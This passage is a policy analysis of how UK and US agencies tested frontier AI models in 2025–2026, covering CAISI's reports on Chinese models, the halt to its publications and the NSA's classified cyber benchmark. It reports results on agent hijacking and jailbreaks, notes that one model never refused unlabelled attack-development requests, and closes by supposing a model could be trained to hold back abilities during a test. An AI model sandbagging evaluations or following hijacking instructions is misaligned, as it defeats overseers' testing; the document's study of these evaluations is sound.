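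It is less clear how quickly this will affect real companies. In September, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had released fixes at record rates since the summer, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. After the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh argued in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models had changed the risks for every organisation.

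### Publishing results while working with secret agencies

The institute published these figures even though the NCSC, part of an intelligence agency, had reviewed the test. It also released a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and had earlier described The Last Ones in a research paper. Over roughly the same period, the US centre stopped issuing public reports. Britain's experience shows that a government tester can work closely with secret agencies and still publish which models it tested, under what conditions and how well they did.

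Publishing the results made them easier to judge. The institute disclosed the setup error and the absence of defenders, so journalists could explain both to their readers. If officials had announced only that a model had passed a secret threshold, nobody outside government could have known about either problem.

But the institute may have found it easy to publish because its ranges contained few secrets. It built Zero Energy with a commercial company and followed widely known advice on defending networks. If the NCSC drew on classified knowledge, it could do so while reviewing the design, without revealing any of it in the published results. An agency that tested a model against its own secret hacking methods would have more to hide. It could still publish a success rate, but outsiders would have to trust its description of the test.

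### Criticism of the security focus

Critics of the 2025 name change thought the institute was abandoning part of its original purpose. The technology news site eWeek called the decision not to focus on bias or free speech a significant departure from the institute's 2023 mandate to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms. Beaumont arrived from GCHQ later that year, and Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw his appointment as a further step away from safety and towards security and defence.

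The AI Now Institute, whose chief AI scientist had criticised Anthropic's nuclear classifier, was more worried about the partnership with Dstl. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, it interpreted the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. It warned that such systems could threaten national security because they are vulnerable to hacking. Testing whether a model can help an attacker would not address this concern.

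The government replied that little had changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle also told the Commons committee that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. It ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and had a separate programme on using AI responsibly.

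This reply is only partly convincing. If the original mandate included social harms, ruling out a focus on bias did narrow it, even if the institute had done little work on bias. The government has also since abolished Kyle's department, which weakens the assurance that someone else would handle the issue.

The critics' case is weaker if they mean that the institute stopped caring about dangers from AI itself. Kyle wrote that the government must not ignore risks that come from the models rather than from people who misuse them. In March 2026 a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed autonomous systems among the institute's subjects, along with hacking and chemical or biological risks. Three months later the minister in the Lords said that the institute was looking closely at alignment, the problem of making models behave as their developers intend.

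Another possible conflict received less attention. On the day of the name change, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and help the economy grow. The department that oversaw the testing of Anthropic's models was therefore also seeking the company's help. The institute already had a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it depends on them for early access, and the agreement gave its department a further reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

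## The US centre's company agreements and the halt to its public reports, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and gave it a new list of tasks. He told the centre to focus its national security tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

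Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". He may have meant risks that evaluators can show in a test, such as a model writing a working attack on a piece of software, rather than only forecast. The new remit does not mention privacy, discrimination or models that act without human direction, all of which Biden's 2024 memorandum had assigned to the institute, though the words "such as" allow for other subjects. Lutnick also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but gave no examples.

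Some of CAISI's new tasks concerned foreign competition. It was to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and look for backdoors, hidden features that let an outsider control a system or make it misbehave. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The body that tests American models thus also has to defend their makers' interests abroad. This gives outsiders a reason to want to see the test results, though it doesn't make the tests biased.

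In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration asked CAISI to study frontier models from China for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the evaluations "as appropriate". Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, quoted the instruction in a letter to Lutnick a year later.

### What the companies agreed to

The institute made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had also renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships" to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. These almost certainly included the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not say which terms had changed. In his letter, Khanna cites reports that CAISI later removed documents about its agreements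 with companies, and asks why.

Under the agreements, a company gives the centre access to a model before the public can use it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, states that the centre used cloud services to access the OpenAI and Anthropic models it used for comparison.

The company often reduces or removes the model's safeguards. The GLM-5.2 report gives a rare example. In its ability tests, the centre used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards, the separate filters that surround a model. But the models were still trained to refuse harmful requests, so their scores may be too low.

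Specialists from other agencies may join the evaluation, partly through the TRAINS Taskforce. The centre can share its findings with the company, which decides whether to change its product. The centre can also retest the model after release. NIST does not describe any power to delay a release.

NIST says the agreements also "support testing in classified environments". This wording shows only that the agreements allow such testing, and CAISI's own remit is to lead unclassified evaluations. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* nevertheless reported that the models "will be tested" in classified environments.

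By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not yet been released. NIST did not say how many took place in a classified setting. The centre can evaluate the same model before and after release, so the total may cover fewer than 40 models. NIST has published only a few of these evaluations.

NIST credits the agreements with "voluntary product improvements" but names none. OpenAI has described one from 2025, when CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent. The centre found weaknesses that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. Because the testing was private, OpenAI was able to fix them before anyone published the details.

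Industry groups welcomed the 2026 agreements. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was "the right institutional home" for this work within government.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek's models

CAISI's public reports of 2025 and 2026 were mainly about Chinese models. Many of these are open-weight, so CAISI could download them without an agreement. The best-known report, from September 2025, examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

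According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others private tests it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
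| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions |
| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives |

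In the hijacking tests, an AI agent was doing a task for a user when it came across instructions from an attacker. In simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. The ratio of 12 is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. It could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, which are very different risks for a business choosing a model.

The jailbreaking result is clearer. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. CAISI used a common one, and it worked on DeepSeek's model almost every time.

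The cost result was more surprising, because DeepSeek had a reputation for low prices. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper American model as GPT-5 mini. A model with a low price per word can cost more to use if it needs many more words to finish a task.

Lutnick used the report to promote American products. He said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The results support much of what he said about DeepSeek, but tests of one company's models cannot show that all foreign AI is dangerous.

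CAISI's next major report on DeepSeek was less flattering to American companies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, found that the new model was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, its closest American competitor, on five of seven benchmarks. This is some evidence that the centre's staff reported their findings regardless of what the secretary wanted.

The same report shows why independent tests are useful. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. The gap was much wider on PortBench, a software test CAISI had built and kept private, where they scored 44% and 60%. CAISI had also chosen its full set of benchmarks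 in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worse.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from exam design that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of success is:

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93% of the time.

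A single score hides large differences between subjects. V4 Pro almost matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scored 32% on a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI ran only some of the puzzles on V4 Pro and estimated its results on the rest.

### The reported order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The pause was to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Trump had signed that order a week earlier, and it gave the NSA a leading role in testing models' hacking ability.

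The order reportedly came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The Journal's sources also described a disagreement inside the administration, in which some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within government.

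The text of the instruction is not public, so it is unclear whether it covered all reports or only those on American models. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but did not clarify which reports the instruction covered.

The first protest from Congress came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, who wrote on 30 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces the letter. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible", which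 would still let officials withhold sensitive details.

Five Democratic senators raised a broader complaint on 3 August, in a letter about restrictions on Anthropic's models (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). On 12 June, three days after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department did not fully lift the restrictions until 30 June.

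The department had cited a national security concern without saying what it was. According to the senators, the government later described it as a narrow jailbreak finding. The senators asked which agencies evaluate models, what standards they use and whether independent experts can take part. They did not mention the halt to CAISI's reports, but the episode shows why such reports matter, since customers around the world lost access to a product because of a test result they could not see.

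Ten days later Khanna asked Lutnick why CAISI "was blocked from publishing model assessment reports", and why it no longer published the findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship that the Action Plan had asked for. The June order may not explain that second change, because CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published a month before the order, covered hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics, but not censorship.

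### What has appeared since

CAISI resumed some publication within about six weeks. On 17 July it released a summary, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), along with the full report. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, and similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it well behind even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

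None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, a much better result than DeepSeek's in 2025. But the model answered more of the sensitive biological questions than American models did.

On 23 July the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated attack on a small company, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

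In another test, the models had to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious kind of attack lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 produced no attacks of this kind for the 41 flaws, while the best American models produced them for 20 flaws on average. The report appeared four days before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, when the information was probably most useful to defenders.

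Both reports dealt with hacking, one of the dangers that had reportedly prompted the halt. The GLM-5.2 report included hacking scores for named American models tested without their outer filters. The administration therefore seems to have allowed CAISI to publish sensitive results about Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. The centre does not appear to have published a report mainly about an American model since June.

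The centre also does not appear to have published a report on any newly tested model since July, although it updated its Kimi K3 assessment on 12 August. It has helped with other publications, including NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift and the DualChem chemistry benchmark, but neither replaces a report on a particular model. NIST also announced a test platform in July, but it has a different purpose. Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

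### Whether the results should be secret

The GLM-5.2 report includes a result that could help an attacker. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without stating a harmful purpose. A criminal who read this would know which model to download and how to phrase a request.

Secrecy would give only limited protection here, because the criminal could learn the same thing by trying the model. Secrecy makes more sense for weaknesses that a developer hasn't yet fixed, such as the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and the centre could publish those findings after the fix.

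Foreign rivals could also learn from the reports. The GLM-5.2 report shows that Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points for turning software flaws into attacks, while GLM-5.2 earned 21%. A Chinese developer who read this could decide to work on that skill. But Mythos Preview was already famous for its hacking ability, so a rival could have guessed most of what the figures showed.

The argument is stronger for unreleased models. A report could reveal an ability that the developer had not announced, and the developer might then stop cooperating, since the agreements are voluntary. The centre could avoid this by waiting to publish until the model was released.

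Without the centre's public reports, outsiders have to rely more on the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims depend entirely on tests by the companies or by outside evaluators they choose. This overstates the problem, because the British institute also publishes tests, but the concern is reasonable. The centre's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both found that the developer's own results made the model look better than the centre's results did. American developers have the same incentive to choose flattering benchmarks.

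Researchers also lose a way to compare models from different companies. CAISI tests these models on the same tasks with similar computing limits. If two companies report hacking scores from different tests, those scores don't show which model is more dangerous. The centre could publish its comparisons without revealing its private questions or the text of a successful attack.

Publication also lets outsiders see the limits of a result, as it does with the British tests. For example, the Kimi K3 report shows that the model's overall hacking score comes from a single benchmark.

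### Money, leadership and independence

The centre's leadership has been unstable. Its new director, Collin Burns, left in April 2026 after four days. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer, Anthropic. Chris Fall then took over and resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

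The US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published on 8 November. By then the centre had been renamed CAISSI, probably because Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order.

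The Associated Press also reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be able to set policy. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

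The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a test result. But if the Journal's account of June is correct, White House officials could already decide what the centre published, months before the new reporting arrangement. The article also said that the centre had stopped publishing its research, although the centre had published two reports on Chinese models in July. The claim still seems accurate for American models, where the centre's work with the industry creates the strongest need for an outside check.

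## The NSA's classified tests of hacking ability, June to December 2026

In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA the lead role in judging how well AI models can hack, a week before officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says one of his reasons was Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic introduced in April. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding unknown software flaws and turning them into attacks. Instead, the company gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

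These organisations soon reported large numbers of flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos had helped it deal with more than 400 security bugs in April. Anthropic later said that 50 companies had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. All these figures come from Anthropic and its partners. Finley reported that more than 100 security experts and executives told the government in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good". They were asking officials to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger.

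The NSA was apparently an early user of Anthropic's Mythos. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the agency had access to the model. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not relax its limits on some military uses of its models.

In May officials were reportedly debating whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should oversee the testing of new models. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted both involved. He thought it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Trump largely settled the matter on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409.

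### Senator Warner's account

Finley reported that Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing nine days later that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner said he heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force.

No official has confirmed Warner's version on the record, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The defence editor of The Economist wrote on X that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relays his account, which describes the work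 as a red-teaming exercise to test the security of internal networks. He and the Associated Press could have been citing the same official.

Finding a vulnerability is much easier than breaking in. A tester who notices that a server runs an outdated program has found a vulnerability, but still has to write an attack that works on that server, get past any other defences and reach the protected data. In the British institute's simulated networks, models have often completed many of these steps without finishing the attack.

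Even the milder version is worrying, because classified systems should be among the government's best protected. But it omits most of the details needed to judge the result. The testers may have given Mythos a login, a map of the network or the software's source code, any of which would have made the task easier. It is also unknown how much people guided the model, or how long the NSA's human red teams would have taken to find the same flaws. If they usually find similar flaws in a day, Mythos mainly saved them time.

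### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for companies. They had to consult other officials, including the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST.

The benchmark is a process for measuring "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Under the order, the NSA's director makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has reached it, or both. Critics of the order generally assume it means both.

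Before deciding, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, had a guaranteed say in designing the process, but the order does not require the director to consult it when judging a model. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model did.

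Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and how officials may use the model. The developer and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

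The 30 days in the order come before release to the trusted partners, though many news reports described them as coming before public release. The order does not specify how long the partners then have the model before the public does. A company that planned to give its partners a model on 1 May could give the government access from 1 April and wait until June to sell the model to the public.

The order also says that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for requiring a licence, but they keep any powers to block models under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

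An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days instead of 30. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to the Miami Herald, the administration had also considered mandatory reviews but dropped them. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, reportedly led the opposition to the draft. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes him calling the change to 30 days a "game changer", because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

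Thirty days is probably long enough to run a hacking test. The British institute's hardest simulated attack took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of about 15 hours, and SecureBio had only three weeks with the same model before its release. Preparing classified computers for a new model could take much longer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a shortage of advanced chips had made it harder for the NSA, the CIA and other agencies to test or use the newest models on classified networks. Those agencies mainly use Amazon's cloud, and Amazon had announced a $50 billion programme to upgrade its computing services for government. That sum covers far more than testing, but it is a rough indication of the cost of running large models on government systems.

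The order relies on existing budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress. The briefing warns that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models in government systems could also attract hackers.

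### One imaginary model in the process

Suppose a company has nearly finished a model called Heron and decides to cooperate fully. The table shows how its review might go, using invented dates and scores.

| Date | What happens | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company asks the government whether Heron is covered | Nothing |
| 2–8 March | The NSA runs its benchmark, and Heron completes 14 of 20 tasks | Nothing, because the tasks and score are secret |
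| 9 March | The NSA's director compares the score with the threshold, consults other officials and designates Heron as covered | Nothing, unless the company or the government announces it |
| 10 March–8 April | Government specialists test Heron further | Nothing |
| 10 March–8 April | Officials and the company choose 80 trusted partners | Nothing, unless someone discloses the names |
| 9 April | The partners receive Heron and start looking for flaws in their own systems | Perhaps an announcement from the company |
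| 14 May | The company releases Heron | The finished product |

Customers might therefore first hear of Heron ten weeks after the review began. They would not know that it had been close to the threshold, or what the specialists had found. The company could know little more if officials judged it inappropriate to share the score.

The NSA also needs some form of access to run the benchmark in the first week of March, before the 30 days start. The order does not limit how long this earlier stage may take. If the NSA spent six weeks deciding whether Heron was covered, it could still ask for the full 30 days.

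A mistake in the benchmark would be hard to catch. If four of the 20 tasks contained an error that let any model pass, Heron's true score might be 10, and the government might have designated it wrongly. The British institute disclosed a similar problem, a setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The order does not require the NSA to disclose such errors, and it gives the company no way to appeal.

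The company could instead refuse to take part. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours lighter regulation, wrote in a post on X that Breaking Defense quoted, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." This matches the order's wording, but the NSA would find it hard to test an unreleased model without the company's help and would probably have to wait until Heron was on sale. The label carries no legal penalty, though it could worry customers or, for a company that sells security tools, attract them.

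If Heron's weights were open, the NSA would not review it before release. In August the White House told major developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models. That same month Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was promoting worldwide use of American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exemption protects small developers from delay but is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall an open model that proves dangerous, while a company can switch off a closed one.

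### What NSPM-11 provides on testing

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-25. NSPM-11 is mainly about getting AI into use quickly at defence and intelligence agencies, so the tests it describes mostly check whether a system will work reliably for the government. The executive order instead deals with whether a model could help an attacker.

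The text, in The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), has four main provisions on testing:

- Agencies must test the AI they adopt for security and function.
- A plan for more computing power, due by 3 September, should include an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.
- By 3 October the NSA and other agencies had to form partnerships with willing companies to protect American models from theft and copying, which could include joint red-team exercises.
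- Also by 3 October, the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard test methods for national security AI, at whatever classification level was appropriate.

The partnerships run through the NSA's AI Security Center. By October it had become the Super Intelligence Security Center, according to an NSA press release (2026). The memorandum also promised a classified annex, which could contain further instructions on testing.

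In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the Arms Control Association, a group that follows weapons policy, treated the language on testing as a departure from earlier guidance and a sign of growing caution. But NSPM-11 requires less for the dangers that NSM-25 had covered. It does not mention nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical tests, so the Energy Department no longer has a presidential instruction to evaluate new models, share the results by a deadline or report on them every year.

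The Commerce Department's centre, CAISI, also lost its duty under NSM-25 to test models for hacking, weapons and autonomous behaviour, and its position as the companies' main contact for safety tests. It could continue most of this work under its 2025 remit and its agreements with companies, and the NNSA could continue red teaming voluntarily. But a future head of either body could now drop the work without breaking a presidential instruction.

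One provision seems relevant to Anthropic, although the memorandum does not name the company. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including the policy that no company should be able to disable a system the military depends on. Agencies may make exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore keep testing a company's models for danger after it stops using them for ordinary work.

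### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House had met the 1 August deadline but that officials would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. Officials also withheld the measurements that testers would use and the date when companies would begin, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). On 4 August, officials discussed the framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026).

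KEYT, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported confusion inside AI companies about which types of models the government would review. A White House official replied that the administration was still working with industry to put the framework into practice.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies to obtain the document, according to Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* bases this on a letter from the National Cyber Director's office, not an anonymous source.

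On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, gave one of the few public accounts of the agency's plans when he told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He mentioned many conversations with frontier companies but did not say which were taking part or whether any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that "access" could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy on government computers or using a model to test the security of classified networks. His remarks did not establish that the programme of pre-release tests was fully running.

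Some form of review seems to have begun before the framework was ready. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an informal process over the summer, in which OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before a wider release. De Mooy, a policy consultant, writes that roughly 100 organisations had approved access to frontier models, with no published criteria for choosing them. She thinks companies went along because resisting would probably have hurt them more. If she is right, companies were under pressure to take part even though the law didn't require it.

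### How the NSA lost part of its access to Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's export order of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone and soon interfered with the NSA's work. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) contrasted the export order with the executive order, which was voluntary and avoided a licensing system. Under the export order, Anthropic had to apply for individual licences and faced penalties if it did not comply.

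There are two explanations for the directive, which could both be true. Anthropic said officials told the company that they acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Fortune, 2026). One unnamed person told Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Neither explanation involves a result from the NSA's classified benchmark, which was not due for another seven weeks.

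Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5 as well. Two unnamed people told Defense One about this, and one said some analysts learned of it on 19 June. The other thought the agency might still have access to earlier versions under older arrangements. The official quoted by The Economist's defence editor went further, saying the NSA's red teams no longer had Mythos because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing.

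Two weeks earlier, Trump had signed NSPM-11, which was meant to stop companies from cutting off AI that national security staff relied on. The government's own directive caused this interruption.

The Commerce Department let approved partners use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the remaining restrictions at the end of the month. It did not say how many partners it approved or how it chose them, according to GovCon Wire. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said Anthropic had worked with the government on the risks and had committed to developing standards and protocols for future releases. Anthropic made that commitment after an export order took its best models off the market, so it is a poor example of voluntary cooperation.

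By August the NSA was again using versions of Mythos experimentally, according to New York Times reporting that Defense One summarises. Unnamed current and former officials said the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating whether Mythos could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

### Objections to the NSA's double role

One of critics' two main objections to giving the NSA this job is that its director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch mistakes. In an article for the federation, Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory do technical work for the government,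 already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI companies. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

This would probably improve the tests, since a second team might notice a broken task or a badly chosen threshold. But the centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. They hold contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark was poor. The assessors' general conclusions would be harder to ignore if they were published.

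The other objection is that the NSA hacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones. An article in Tech Policy Press questioned the choice of an intelligence agency as the main evaluator and warned that its secrecy could damage trust in the United States and abroad. During the 30 days, the NSA might use a model to find a flaw in widely used software. It could tell the software's maker, which would protect its users, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The order lists "use" among the subjects that access rules should cover, so the framework may forbid this, but outsiders can't check.

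The NSA also has a reason to set the threshold low. The framework gives the government early access only to covered models, and Kosiba has said the agency wants access to all of them. A low threshold could be sensible caution or a way to get access to more models, and outsiders could not tell which.

Supporters reply that no other agency has the same skills. Jim VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the technical ability and staff to red team the best models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 2026). The argument is most convincing for code-breaking and for tests on classified networks, where outsiders lack both the knowledge and the access. It is less convincing for ordinary hacking tests, since CAISI has run many of these and the British institute built a demanding one with a commercial partner.

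There is also an argument for keeping the threshold secret. If the NSA announced that a model became covered when it completed 12 of 20 tasks, a company that wanted to avoid review could train its model to complete only 11, or to hold back its best abilities during the test. A description of the tasks could also show foreign governments which hacking methods the NSA considers most valuable.

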